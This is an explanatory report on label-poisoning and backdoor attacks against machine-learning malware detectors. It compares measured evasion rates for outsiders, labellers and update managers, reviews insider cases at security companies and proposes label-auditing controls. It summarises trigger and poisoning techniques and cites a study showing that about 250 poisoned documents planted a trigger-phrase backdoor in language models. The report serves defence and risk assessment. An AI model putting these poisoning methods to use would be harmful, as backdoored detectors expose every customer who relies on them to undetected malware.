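An earlier test by one of the team supports this. Di Cesare (2022) retrained a ready-made MalConv on marked malware labelled "benign", as described in the thesis summary *TriggerOne*. The retrained detector let through 97% of marked malware, but its accuracy on benign files dropped from 99.9% to 92.7%. That means false alarms on about one harmless program in fourteen, which would have customers complaining within hours.

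The 97% is not comparable with the later figures because Di Cesare used different data and a training procedure that gave the attacker deeper control over the network. The result is also not an independent confirmation, because the thesis and the 2023 paper come from the same group. It does show that the basic effect did not depend on one set of files.

### Thirty per cent of what?

All four of the best dirty-label results came at a poisoning rate of 30%. D'Onghia and colleagues do not make clear what the 30% is a percentage of, and other passages in their paper support different interpretations.

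Abbasi and colleagues measure the poisoning rate against the whole training set. When a vendor updates an existing detector, the whole training set could mean the new files alone or the new and old files together. D'Onghia and colleagues equate 0.1% with 32 files in an update set of 32,000, although they describe an update set about twice that size. Elsewhere they equate 3% with 15,000 files, which implies a total of 500,000, the size of the original training set.

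| If the total is | 30% would be |
|---|---|
| 32,000 files | 9,600 files |
| 64,000 files | 19,200 files |
| 500,000 files | 150,000 files |

The last reading is hard to accept, because 150,000 poisoned files would not fit into an update set of 64,000. Either of the others could be right. It is also unclear whether the poisoned files replaced correctly labelled malware or were added to it. If they replaced it, the detector had less ordinary malware to learn from, which might explain part of the drop in detection.

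Even 9,600 false labels would be a lot to enter by hand, so the attacker would probably need control over a labelling rule or the update set.

An insider may be able to succeed with a poisoning rate below 30%. D'Onghia and colleagues report no dirty-label results at lower rates, so their experiment doesn't show where the attack begins to fail. In the same paper, a more elaborate trigger fooled MalConv every time at a rate of 0.1%, using correctly labelled files and an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Being able to set labels as well would not make that attacker's task harder.

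The 91% evasion rate came from the simple trigger at 30%. The figure of 32 false labels comes from a different result, so it would be a mistake to claim that an insider achieved 91% evasion with 32 false labels.

### The attacker's knowledge and control

The simulated insider knew the network's design, parameters and training data. He et al. argue that such assumptions make attacks on malware detectors less practical, especially backdoor attacks. This objection is strong for outsiders, who would have to steal the model or build an imitation, but weaker for an update manager, who may have access to the design, parameters and data as part of the job.

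The attacker in the experiment knows things about the network that an ordinary labeller probably doesn't. The experiment does not include an insider who can set labels but knows nothing about the network, so it doesn't show how much of that knowledge the attack needs.

To follow the progressive rule, the attacker has to watch the loss on the poisoned files and stop training when it levels off. This requires a list of those files and control of the training run. If an honest colleague runs the training, a labeller can't control when it stops. The colleague may stop too early for the backdoor to form, or continue long enough to strengthen it.

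The conservative rule is closer to what an honest engineer might do, because it relies only on detecting ordinary malware. For a labeller acting alone, 79% to 82% is therefore a better guide than 90% to 91%, though still a rough one, because the vendor's real stopping rule will be different.

The experiment is good evidence that an insider who could both label training data and manage model updates could have planted a working backdoor in these networks. It is much weaker evidence about what someone who can only label the files in their queue could do.

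Both network designs date from 2018, as does the newest malware in the update, and commercial detectors have changed since then. Many detectors use lists of prepared features instead of raw bytes. The researchers also attacked the networks alone, without the signatures and behavioural checks that surround a detector in a real product. The mechanism still applies to any detector that learns from labels, but these differences make the percentages a poor guide to how well the attack would work against a product on sale in 2026.

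### The lack of repetitions

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the insider experiment since 2023. Research on backdoors in malware detectors has continued, but nearly all of it assumes a weaker attacker. *PBP* (2024), a paper about removing such backdoors, notes that recent work assumes an attacker who cannot control the labels. Two papers from autumn 2026, one by Xin and colleagues and the other titled *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, still make that assumption.

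This makes sense because false labels make the attacker's job easier, and researchers get little credit for showing that an easier attack works.

Xin and colleagues add that antivirus platforms vet labels strictly, which typically limits attackers to files with correct labels. This fairly describes what an outsider faces, but it assumes that the people vetting the labels can be trusted, and an insider attacker may be one of them.

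Image research gives another reason to discount attacks with false labels, but it applies poorly to malware. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks* (2024) acknowledges that these attacks perform impressively but notes that human inspection can expose them, because a photograph of a dog labelled "cat" is visibly wrong. A malicious program labelled benign looks like any other program until someone analyses it, and He and colleagues note that labelling software takes specialised knowledge. The staff best able to recognise a false label often do the same job as the person who set it.

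The missing experiments would be fairly easy to specify. Researchers could use a current detector, a realistic share of malware and a stopping rule that the attacker does not choose, then measure how often malware evades detection as the number of false labels falls from thousands to a few dozen. A vendor could run this test on its own pipeline without publishing anything, and would learn how many false labels its controls have to catch.

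## What an outsider, a labeller and an update manager can each do

A vendor deciding how much to spend on supervising its staff needs to know what they could do that an outsider could not. If anyone who can upload a file can plant the same backdoor as a labeller, controls on labellers will add very little protection.

D'Onghia and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they attacked the same two networks, MalConv and AvastNet, with and without control of the labels. Their outsider put a simple mark on benign programs and relied on the vendor to collect them and label them correctly. At most 8.5% of marked malware then got past MalConv, which missed 4% of malware even after an honest update. AvastNet missed up to 39.4%, but only at poisoning rates the researchers call unrealistic. An insider who could also set false labels got 79% to 91% of marked malware past these networks.

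However, the elaborate trigger that fooled MalConv every time used correctly labelled files. The attacker had full knowledge of the network, which D'Onghia and colleagues found could affect the outcome. An employee who copies the model for an outside partner may therefore help to plant a backdoor without changing any labels, and a review of label changes would not detect it.

### Outsiders who cannot set labels

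Severi and colleagues had already shown that an outsider can do much better against detectors that use prepared lists of features. They poisoned 6,000 benign files, 1% of a training set from EMBER, the predecessor of EMBER2024. A detector built from many small decision trees then caught less than 3% of the marked malware it had previously recognised. Its false positive rate rose by less than 0.1 percentage points.

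That attacker knew the model and could give the chosen features any values found in benign software, even if no working program could have them. Severi and colleagues then allowed only changes that their tool could make to real Windows programs. The attacker could see only a substitute model or the real model's answers. Under these limits, the detectors caught 45% to 57% of marked malware. When the attacker also had only a fifth of the training data and used a less conspicuous trigger, detection fell by only about 11 percentage points at the same poisoning rate.

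An evasion rate of about 50% is still a serious failure. A detector classifies a file the same way on every customer's machine, so a file that evades it once can evade it for every customer.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) observed in *Jigsaw Puzzle* that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone's malware but their own. They designed a trigger to work only in combination with traits that one malware family shares. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, or roughly 100 Android apps, the detector missed 74% to 98% of the chosen family's malware when it carried the trigger, depending on which of ten families they chose. The detector also missed 9% to 66% of malware from other families when it carried the trigger, so the trigger was less selective than they intended.

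Those figures describe a best case for the attacker, who had all the training data and a local model of the same design. When the attacker had only a tenth of the data, success on three of the families ranged from 49% to 95%. The researchers obtained these results by altering the lists of features that describe apps, but the attack still worked when they altered the apps themselves.

An outsider's success also depends on which benign files they mark. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* reports tests on part of EMBER2024 at a poisoning rate of 1%. With one kind of trigger, the evasion rate was 16% when the researchers marked benign files at random and 99% when they marked those that resembled malware. Here too, the researchers altered lists of features and did not build working programs. Xin and colleagues point out that finding suitable benign files requires knowing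 the features the detector uses, which an outsider may not know.

Xin and colleagues assumed less knowledge and modified real programs. Their attacker could submit files to the existing detector and see its scores, but knew nothing about its design. They poisoned 320 of 32,000 training files. Averaged over five training runs on MalConv, the evasion rate was 5% with the mark alone and between 65% and 73% with their method. On MalConvGCG, a later version of the network, their method raised the rate only from 10% to 14%.

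But the later network missed more than 99% of marked malware at the same poisoning rate when Xin and colleagues combined their method with a stronger trigger from other researchers.

In laboratory tests, outsiders have matched the insider's evasion rates without setting any labels. But in those tests the poisoned files went straight into the training data, while a real outsider needs the vendor to collect the files and accept them as benign. Xin and colleagues checked the second condition by sending 200 poisoned files to VirusTotal. The files averaged about 0.5 detections each, and only 1% drew five or more. A vendor that followed EMBER2024's rule that a benign file must have no detections would have discarded some of them. An employee who assembles the update set does not depend on either condition.

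### Outsiders who induce false labels

An outsider who cannot set a label may still be able to cause a false one. Lan and colleagues disguised harmless Android apps as malware, which also damaged detectors trained on those apps. Poisoning 1% of the training data reduced performance by 15% when the detectors had to keep false positives low. Making a detector flag one chosen benign app took only 0.015% of the training data and, in some configurations, five altered copies of the app. The work appeared first as a preprint and then, in March 2026, in a journal.

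These labels wrongly mark harmless software as malicious, which doesn't help a criminal who wants malware to go undetected. The attack would be more useful to someone who wants to damage a software company's reputation, or to a government that wants to suppress an app.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, got malware labelled benign and benign files labelled malicious. To get a benign label, they made tiny changes to malware until an antivirus engine stopped flagging it. They tested 13 engines one at a time, and this worked for an average of 91% of the malware they tried. The altered files did not have to run, because they were only meant to enter a training set and make the trained detector miss the original, working malware.

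Next, they combined the 13 engines into one source of labels, which called a file benign only if no engine flagged it. They trained eight detectors on data that included 100 poisoned files for each of 30 malicious programs, about 0.06% of the training data per program. On average, the detectors missed 97% of these programs, while their performance on ordinary files barely changed. The attacker needed no knowledge of the detectors. Poisoned files made up 3.7% of the data in total because the researchers attacked 60 programs at once, half of them benign. When they targeted only one program, a well-known piece of ransomware, all eight detectors missed it with 0.06% of the data poisoned.

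A criminal would have much less need of an insider if this worked on the label sources that vendors actually use, but it has not yet worked on VirusTotal. When Yang and colleagues submitted 30 altered malicious files, the average number of engines that flagged each one fell from 52 to 29, still far too many for a benign label under any of the usual rules. They estimate that changing only a tiny part of each file would deceive all of the roughly 70 engines, but the platform's query limits prevented them from testing this. The 91% matters more for a vendor that takes its labels from a single engine, perhaps its own.

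Even where the false labels go uncorrected, the attack protects only the programs the attacker chose in advance. In these tests, the engines already recognised all of those programs. A product that also uses signatures could still catch them after its trained detector failed. A general backdoor would be worth more to a criminal group, because it could use the trigger on malware it has not written yet.

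The opposite attack did work on VirusTotal, where an average of 26 engines flagged the benign programs that Yang and colleagues had altered, compared with none before the changes. Outsiders can therefore cause false alarms without an employee's help. They may need that help to get malware through, depending largely on how the vendor decides that a file is benign.

### Labellers who cannot change files

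Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) introduced FLIP, the attack on image classifiers that changes only labels, in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*. They had in mind online platforms where anyone can label images for a small fee and a group of colluding workers could add false labels unnoticed.

The main tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers changed 1,000 labels, or 2% of the total, without altering any images. When they later added the trigger to pictures of trucks, the trained network put 99.4% of them in the attacker's chosen class. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. The attack's success rate dropped to 87% with 500 false labels and to 12% with 150.

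The attack's success depended heavily on the kind of trigger. The 99.4% came from a faint wave pattern across the whole image. With a trigger that altered three pixels, the attack succeeded only 21% of the time, even with 1,000 false labels. Against two other network designs, the wave pattern succeeded 48% and 81% of the time.

The choice of labels also mattered. An attacker who chose them at random had to change about ten times as many to plant a working backdoor, and accuracy on ordinary images dropped quickly. Jha and colleagues used backdoored models they had trained themselves to calculate which labels to change. The attack still worked, though less well, when they knew only part of the training data or assumed the wrong network design. An employee who labels whatever arrives in a queue may not be able to choose files this way.

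All of this evidence concerns images, and the attack may work less well on malware. A wave pattern resembles natural textures in many photographs, so unaltered pictures can probably replace marked ones during training. A short mark in a program file may have no natural equivalent. In that respect it is more like the three-pixel trigger, so the result for malware may be closer to 21% than to 99%.

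However, a labeller may not need a trigger. Jha and colleagues note that false labels alone can easily change a model's answer on particular unmarked inputs. Tests by Yang and colleagues suggest that this might take few false labels for malware. With 100 mislabelled near-copies of a program, the eight detectors missed 97% of the targets, and with five near-copies they still missed 54%. Yang and colleagues had to deceive antivirus engines to get those labels, but a labeller could enter them directly. If the company groups similar files before labelling, one decision might cover all the near-copies.

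A labeller who cannot change files can also work with an outside partner who can. The partner can submit marked malware through the ordinary channels, and the labeller can call it benign. Together they have nearly everything the insider in D'Onghia and colleagues' experiment had, except control of the training run. They still depend on the vendor collecting the files and on the files reaching that labeller.

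### Update managers

An update manager can remove most of the uncertainty that other attackers face. This person chooses the update set, and so decides whether the poisoned files get in and what share of the data they make up.

The update manager can also choose when to stop training, which gave an advantage of 8 to 12 percentage points in the dirty-label experiment. Chance differences between training runs may matter more. When Xin and colleagues repeated their attack on MalConv at a 1% poisoning rate with five different random starting points, the evasion rate varied with a standard deviation of about 20 points. An outsider gets whichever version the vendor trains, but someone who runs the training could repeat it and release the version with the strongest backdoor. Vendors therefore have a reason to keep records of discarded runs as well as released ones.

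Control over testing gives an update manager little extra power if the tests measure only ordinary accuracy, which fell by less than 0.3 points in Xin and colleagues' main experiments. It matters more at a company that also tests for backdoors, because a dishonest manager could skip those tests or choose the files used in them.

An update manager who does not control labels could still attack with correctly labelled files. One attacker fooled MalConv every time this way. Some outsiders have also come close to 100% evasion under favourable conditions, so inside access seems to improve the chance of reaching the highest possible evasion rate more than it raises that rate.

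### The share or the number of poisoned files

Researchers usually report the amount of poison an attack needs as a percentage of the training data, which can mean far more files at a commercial vendor than in a study. Xin and colleagues' 320 files were 1% of their training data, but 1% of a 100-million-file collection is a million files. An insider might relabel 320 files over a few months without anyone noticing, but could not relabel a million by hand.

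A result on language models suggests that the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these documents were enough to make a model of any size tested produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents did not work reliably.

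The simple detector that multiplies odds behaves the same way. If the 20,000 honest files in the counting example grow to 2 million while the mislabelled ones stay at 200, the mark goes from about 197 to about 201 times as common among files labelled benign as among those labelled malicious. The extra honest files don't weaken the backdoor, because none of them carries the mark.

A neural network may be less predictable. It learns from small batches of files, and if 200 of 2 million files are marked, only about one in 300 batches of 32 would contain a marked file. The network might forget the mark between those batches, or training might end before it has learned the mark. Learning to overrule strong evidence that a file is malicious may also be harder than learning to produce gibberish after a rare phrase, which contradicts little else in the training text. The language-model result therefore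 does not establish a threshold for malware detectors.

The malware experiments also don't settle whether an attack's success depends on the number or the share of poisoned files. Most of them kept the size of the training set fixed, so the number and the share rose together. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* used two datasets of different sizes, both with 1% of the files poisoned. With randomly chosen benign files and the same kind of trigger, about 1,200 poisoned files gave an evasion rate of 78% on the older dataset, while about 2,080 gave 16% on the newer one. Neither the share nor the number predicted this result, and the datasets differ in too many ways to say why. In Xin and colleagues' tests on MalConv, raising the number of poisoned files from 320 to 3,200 made no consistent difference.

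The missing test would keep the number of poisoned files fixed and add unpoisoned ones. Until someone runs it, a vendor should not rely on the size of its collection for protection. Size helps even less if the vendor updates its detector only on recent files. If an update set has 32,000 files, 320 poisoned files make up 1% of it, however many millions of older files the company has stored.

### Measured success by type of access

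Except where noted in the table, success means the share of marked malware that the detector missed. The tests used different detectors, data and triggers, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Access | Main assumptions | Poisoning rate | Measured success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, correct labels | Simple mark, and the vendor collects the files | Up to 30% or more | At best 8.5% on MalConv and 39.4% on AvastNet | D'Onghia and colleagues |
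| Outsider, correct labels | Changes possible in real programs, limited view of the model | 1% | 43% to 55% | Severi and colleagues |
| Outsider, correct labels | All training data known, feature lists altered | 0.1% | 74% to 98% for one chosen malware family | *Jigsaw Puzzle* |
| Outsider, correct labels | Real programs, detector's scores visible | 1% | 65% to 73% on MalConv, 14% on MalConvGCG | Xin and colleagues |
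| Outsider who induces false "malicious" labels | Vendor trusts antivirus verdicts | 0.015% | Chosen benign apps flagged, no malware let through | Lan and colleagues |
| Outsider who induces false "benign" labels | Labels come from 13 engines, all of them deceived | 0.06% per target | 97% of chosen, unmarked malware | Yang and colleagues |
| Labeller who cannot change files | Images, with a free choice of which labels to change | 2% | 99.4% with a wave pattern, 21% with three pixels | Jha and colleagues |
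| Full knowledge of the model, correct labels | Knowledge that an update manager may have | 0.1% | 100% on MalConv | D'Onghia and colleagues |
| Control of both labels and updates | Full knowledge and choice of stopping point | 30% | 79% to 91% | D'Onghia and colleagues |

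## Known cases of insiders at security companies

There is no confirmed public case of a labeller or update manager planting a backdoor in a security product. The evasion rates above come from laboratory experiments, so they indicate how much damage an employee could do but not how likely one is to try. The best evidence of that likelihood comes from cases in which staff at security companies abused other kinds of access. Courts or employers have confirmed several of these cases, but others remain allegations, including the only one in which a security company's staff supposedly set out to corrupt labels.

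### A negotiator who worked for both sides

The best-documented case involves ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Angelo Martino was a negotiator at DigitalMint, an Illinois company that helps victims deal with their attackers. According to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*, starting in April 2023 he gave confidential information about five of his clients to the criminals behind the BlackCat ransomware, who paid him for it.

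The information included the limits of the clients' insurance policies. According to court records cited in CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months*, Martino told a BlackCat affiliate to keep refusing offers until he had found out the most a client would pay. One client, a hospitality company, offered $1 million and eventually paid nearly $16.5 million. The five clients paid $75.3 million in total.

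Prosecutors said greed was Martino's only motive. He pleaded guilty, and on 9 July 2026 a federal court in Florida sentenced him to 70 months in prison. Authorities have seized about $10 million of his assets, including a fishing boat and a food truck. The court set a hearing for 17 September to decide how much he must repay.

DigitalMint says that it ran background checks and that Martino hid his conduct by talking to the gang through separate channels. According to the court records, he was already involved in crime when the company hired him in 2022.

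Martino also attacked companies himself, with Kevin Martin, another DigitalMint negotiator, and Ryan Goldberg, who managed incident response at the security company Sygnia. The Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* explains that the three men used BlackCat's ransomware in return for 20% of any ransom. They attacked five companies, one of which, a medical company, paid about $1.2 million. Martin and Goldberg each received four years in prison. Goldberg had tried to flee, and the FBI tracked him through ten countries.

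Only Martino's betrayal of his clients was strictly an insider crime. The Justice Department says the men used their professional skills in the joint attacks on outside companies, and does not mention any access that came with their jobs. But DigitalMint hired Martin after the conspiracy had begun, so for a time it employed two negotiators who were committing crimes together. Requiring a second negotiator to approve each offer would not have helped if that negotiator was Martin.

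### Screenshots, customer records and bug reports

CrowdStrike dismissed an insider in October 2025 for sharing pictures of his computer screen with outsiders. *CrowdStrike denies breach after insider sent internal screenshots to hackers* (Paganini, 2025) quotes the company as saying that nobody had compromised its systems and that it had referred the case to the police. CrowdStrike has not described the man's job, and SecurityWeek found it unclear whether he was an employee, a contractor or a business partner.

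The insider's motive was probably money, but the evidence comes from criminals. The hacking group ShinyHunters claimed that it had offered him $25,000 for access to CrowdStrike's network. It also claimed to have received login cookies from him, but CrowdStrike had cut off his access by then. The group said it had also tried and failed to buy CrowdStrike's internal reports on ShinyHunters. If that is true, it wanted to find out what a security company knew about it, and a labeller could also reveal that.

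The same hackers were openly recruiting insiders at other companies. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found messages from November 2025 in which the hackers asked for staff at insurers, hotels, telecoms companies and other businesses. They also tried to reassure recruits who might be nervous after CrowdStrike fired its insider.

In 2019 an employee of Trend Micro, which makes antivirus software, sold the names, email addresses and support ticket numbers of about 68,000 customers. The employee had gained access to the support database by fraud. Trend Micro dismissed the employee and called in the police, but did not know who had bought the data.

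HackerOne runs programmes in which companies reward outsiders for reporting security flaws. According to The Stack, one of its employees approached seven customers outside the platform in 2022 and used other people's reports to claim rewards. The employee's job was to triage incoming reports, and HackerOne found no access to customer data beyond what that role allowed, according to TechTarget. Software that detects staff opening files outside their role would have found little in this case, and would find little in the case of a dishonest labeller.

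The four companies learned of the abuse in different ways:

| Insider | What alerted the company | Time until the company knew |
|---|---|---|
| DigitalMint negotiator | A notification from the Justice Department | About two years after he began |
| CrowdStrike insider | The company's own investigation | Not disclosed |
| Trend Micro employee | Customers who received scam calls | Nearly three months from first suspicion to confirmation |
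| HackerOne employee | A customer who doubted that a duplicate report was a coincidence | Under three months after the employee gained access |

Customers raised the alarm in two of the four cases because they could see signs of what the insider had done. They would see no such signs of a false "benign" label.

The most senior proven offender is Peter Williams, who was an executive at Trenchant, the cyber division of the defence contractor L3Harris, which develops attack tools. Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026) reports that he stole tools from Trenchant between 2022 and 2025 and sold eight components to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as one of its customers. Trenchant lost an estimated $35 million. Williams was sentenced to 87 months in prison and had to forfeit $1.3 million, a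 house, cryptocurrency and luxury items.

Williams's written contracts paid him for each sale and then periodically for support. A buyer of a backdoor in a vendor's model might want similar terms, since the next retraining could weaken the backdoor.

### The accusation against Kaspersky

The closest precedent for deliberately corrupting labels is an allegation against Kaspersky, reported by Reuters in August 2015 and included in iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. Two anonymous former employees said the company had spent more than ten years tricking rival products into flagging harmless files, with a peak between 2009 and 2013. They said the targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast.

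According to the two sources, Kaspersky assigned researchers for weeks or months at a time to study how rival products recognised malware. Staff then added malicious code to copies of common, legitimate programs and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal. Rivals flagged the altered copies, and some of their products then flagged the originals too. The sources said that the founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks to punish companies he accused of copying his software, and that the company also hoped to gain market share.

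Someone did attack the industry this way. In March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined harmless printer software, and Dennis Batchelder, who led the company's anti-malware research, took about six hours to work out why. The printer software closely resembled a doctored copy that Microsoft had already classed as malicious. Over the following months, his team found thousands of such copies. Avast found doctored network drivers. AVG's former technology chief recalled about four waves of bad samples a year until early 2013.

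Nobody has established who was responsible. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident, and its two sources declined to describe any specific attack in detail. Kaspersky (2015) called the accusation false and the accusers disgruntled. It said it had also been a victim in 2012. It also said that leading vendors had met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the attacks, but had not learned who was behind them.

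Kaspersky admits to a public experiment in 2010. According to Reuters, the company created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that it considered them malicious, and within a week and a half as many as 14 other companies were flagging them. Kaspersky's statement puts the number of files at 20, and KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reports that a German computer magazine created ten. Despite these differences, the experiment is evidence that one vendor's false verdict could spread to many others.

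KrebsOnSecurity also interviewed Boris Sharov, chief executive of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main competitor in Russia. His company had sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified clean files and said they were harmless. Seven products flagged them, and a week later half of the antivirus products did. Sharov stressed that Dr.Web itself never flagged them. He doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked anyone, questioned the timing of the story, and argued that a vendor that analyses every file for itself can't be fooled this way.

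Sharov had little commercial reason to defend a rival, although he had similar tests of his own to justify. His claim about vendors that do their own analysis is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's experience. Two anonymous sources and a known grievance make the story plausible but do not prove it.

Even if the story is true, it is only partly a precedent for an insider attack. The alleged saboteurs were obeying their employer, and they induced false labels from outside the companies they attacked. They also made clean files look malicious, whereas an insider with a backdoor to sell would do the reverse.

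Rivalry between antivirus companies has featured in at least one criminal case. Cluley's *Suspended death sentence for Chinese official in anti-virus kickback plot* relays press reports about Yu Bing, a senior official at China's Ministry of Public Security. A court convicted him of corruption after he took bribes from security companies, reportedly including 4.2 million yuan from the antivirus maker Rising. He also admitted fabricating evidence against an executive at Rising's competitor Micropoint, who spent 11 months in prison on suspicion of spreading malware. Rising has denied framing Micropoint.

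### Malware on an allow-list

Check Point's *Qihoo 360* describes the nearest example of a false verdict that helped criminals. Qihoo 360, a Chinese antivirus maker, accepted apps from a games company for its allow-list. Criminals bribed employees of the games company to slip malware in among the legitimate apps. The malware passed Qihoo's inspection, so Qihoo's antivirus program ignored it. The criminals then posed as buyers on the shopping site Taobao, sent sellers pictures with the malware hidden inside, and stole the sellers' payment passwords.

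The account deserves some caution because it comes from Check Point, another security company, which used it to promote its own mobile product. Check Point describes the mistake at Qihoo as unintentional. Bribing a supplier's staff was enough because Qihoo's reviewers failed to catch what they sent. Attackers who can get onto an allow-list this easily may have little reason to put a backdoor in the trained detector.

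### Sabotage of model training at ByteDance

No insider at a security company has been proven to have tampered with a model, but there is a disputed case at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ByteDance confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously" interfering with the training of an AI model (Fortune, 2024). It had dismissed the intern in August but commented only after rumours spread on Chinese social media.

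ByteDance then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that the company accused him of tampering with code and that a Beijing court had accepted the case. *ByteDance Sues Former Intern for $1.1 Million Over AI Project Sabotage*, on the news aggregator Particle.news, gives the alleged motive as anger over how the company allocated resources. The dismissal is a fact, but no verdict appears to be public, so the sabotage and the motive remain ByteDance's claims.

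If ByteDance's account is right, even an intern had enough access to disrupt model training. But the alleged aim was disruption, which is much easier to notice than a backdoor.

Bitdefender's *Fired Developer Sentenced to Four Years for Using Kill-Switch Malware as Revenge* describes a proven case at an industrial company, Eaton, that also arose from a grievance. Davis Lu, a developer there, planted code that crippled the company's systems in 2019.

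In these few cases, insiders who wanted money sold information and kept the business running, while those with a grievance tried to break something. A backdoor can be sold, so Martino and Williams are probably better models for a colluding labeller than Lu is. A resentful employee would be more likely to reduce the detector's overall accuracy, which ordinary tests can catch.

### Base rates

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* attributes 3% of data breaches to "privilege misuse", meaning that somebody abused legitimate access, compared with 7% in the 2025 edition and 8% in 2024. The report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, according to a summary by the security company SpyCloud, so 3% is about 660 cases.

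SpyCloud also reports that internal actors were involved in 12% of breaches, down from 18%. Verizon attributes 8% of breaches to "miscellaneous errors", so honest mistakes probably account for most of the 12%, which makes it a poor measure of disloyalty.

The drop from 7% to 3% doesn't show that staff have become more honest, because the organisations that supply Verizon with breach data change every year. The number of cases also fell proportionally less than the percentage did. The previous edition covered 12,195 breaches, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, so 7% was about 850 cases.

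For a vendor worried about labels, Verizon's definitions are a bigger problem than the trend. ASIS International quotes Verizon's definition of a breach as an incident with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. Martino's tip-offs would count as a breach, but a labeller could plant a backdoor without adding to the 3%, because a false label discloses no data. The backdoor would count only as an "incident", Verizon's wider category, which includes damage to the integrity of data.

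The percentages are also shares of breaches, so they do not measure the chance that a particular company has a dishonest employee. Estimating that chance would require the number of people with access to labels or updates and the number who had abused it, including those nobody caught, and vendors publish neither figure.

### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

An insider's backdoor becomes a public case only if someone finds it, traces it to a person and discloses it. Suppose each backdoor has a 10% chance of becoming one. If insiders had planted five, the chance of no public case would be 59% (0.9⁵). With thirty, it would be 4%. On that assumption, the lack of public cases is good evidence against dozens of attacks but very little evidence against a handful. If each backdoor had only a 1% chance, even thirty would probably lead to no public case (0.99³⁰ is 74%).

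Nobody knows how many cases there have been, but there are reasons to think the known count is too low. Engineers may dismiss missed malware as churn, and if they do find the flaw, they still have to rule out an outsider or an honest mistake before blaming an insider. Companies don't always want to know who was responsible. After the 2013 attacks, Batchelder told his staff at Microsoft not to try to identify the culprit, because he thought fixing the weakness was more important.

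A company that identifies the insider may not disclose the case. CrowdStrike made its statement about a month after dismissing the insider, once hackers had posted the screenshots online. Trend Micro had customers to warn because criminals had their personal data. A false label exposes nobody's data, so a company may have less reason to disclose it.

Rumours can also circulate for years before anyone is charged. In *The ‘groundbreaking’ case of the cyber experts who allegedly broke bad* (Lyngaas, 2026), a senior Justice Department official says that he or his colleagues had long heard talk of misconduct in the ransomware business and that the Martino case did not shock him. An executive at the incident response firm Coveware adds that ransomware gangs have long courted negotiators, and that some gangs have built ways to pay them without the victim's full knowledge.

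But there may be no reports simply because such attacks are very rare. Criminals can rewrite their malware until scanners miss it, which is cheaper than bribing a labeller and involves no accomplice who might confess. A gang that collects $16 million from one victim could certainly afford the bribe, but it can often evade scanners without one. An insider's backdoor would probably appeal most to an attacker who wants many different pieces of malware to go undetected for a long time, such as an intelligence service. An intelligence service's recruits are also less likely than Martino to appear in public court records.

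## Checking the labels

Customers can't report false "benign" labels, so the vendor has to look for them itself. The best time is before training, when someone can still correct a false label by editing its entry. After training, the label's effect is spread across the detector's parameters.

### A record of every label

A vendor needs a record of label changes to audit them. Each entry should include the file's fingerprint, the old and new verdicts, the time, the person or rule responsible, and the evidence. It should also include the number of files the decision covered, because one verdict on a group can label hundreds. The record should also include changes to labelling rules.

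Evidence is the most important entry to require. A reviewer can test both claims in "Valid signature from the printer's manufacturer, no network traffic when run in isolation", but has nothing to check in "Looks clean". The engine results should be saved on the day of the verdict, because they change later and an honest analyst may need to show why the verdict was reasonable at the time.

The record has to be permanent, so staff correct a mistake by adding an entry, and nobody, including the database administrator, can edit or delete an old one. A common technique is to store a fingerprint of the previous entry in each new one, so that altering an old entry breaks every later link. An administrator who could rebuild the whole chain could still hide a change, so someone outside the labelling team should keep copies of the latest fingerprint. These measures don't stop a labeller from entering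 a false reason.

### Second opinions

The most direct check is for a second person to label the same file without seeing the first verdict or the reasons for it. Reviewers who see a colleague's verdict may look for grounds to agree with it, and a dishonest colleague can supply them. The vendor should also pick the second labeller at random.

Careful people disagree about malware fairly often. For *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools* (2026), a study of software that recognises how malware has been compressed or disguised, two researchers independently labelled 5% of their samples. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.81. Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by luck:

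kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.81 means the two labelers disagreed on up to 19% of the files. They were sorting malware into detailed categories, which is harder than separating malicious files from benign ones. A vendor should still expect regular disagreements and needs a third person to settle them.

A company can also check labellers by planting files with known answers in their queues. *DAiSEE* (2016), which presents 12,583 video clips labelled by 1,690 online workers, used reference answers for 1,157 clips to find and remove unreliable workers. Those 1,157 clips were chosen so that every worker had labelled some of them.

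Planted test files measure a labeller's competence better than their loyalty. A labeller colluding with an outside partner can label every planted file correctly and mislabel only the files that partner has submitted. Planting is still worthwhile because it reduces careless mistakes, which makes deliberate ones easier to spot.

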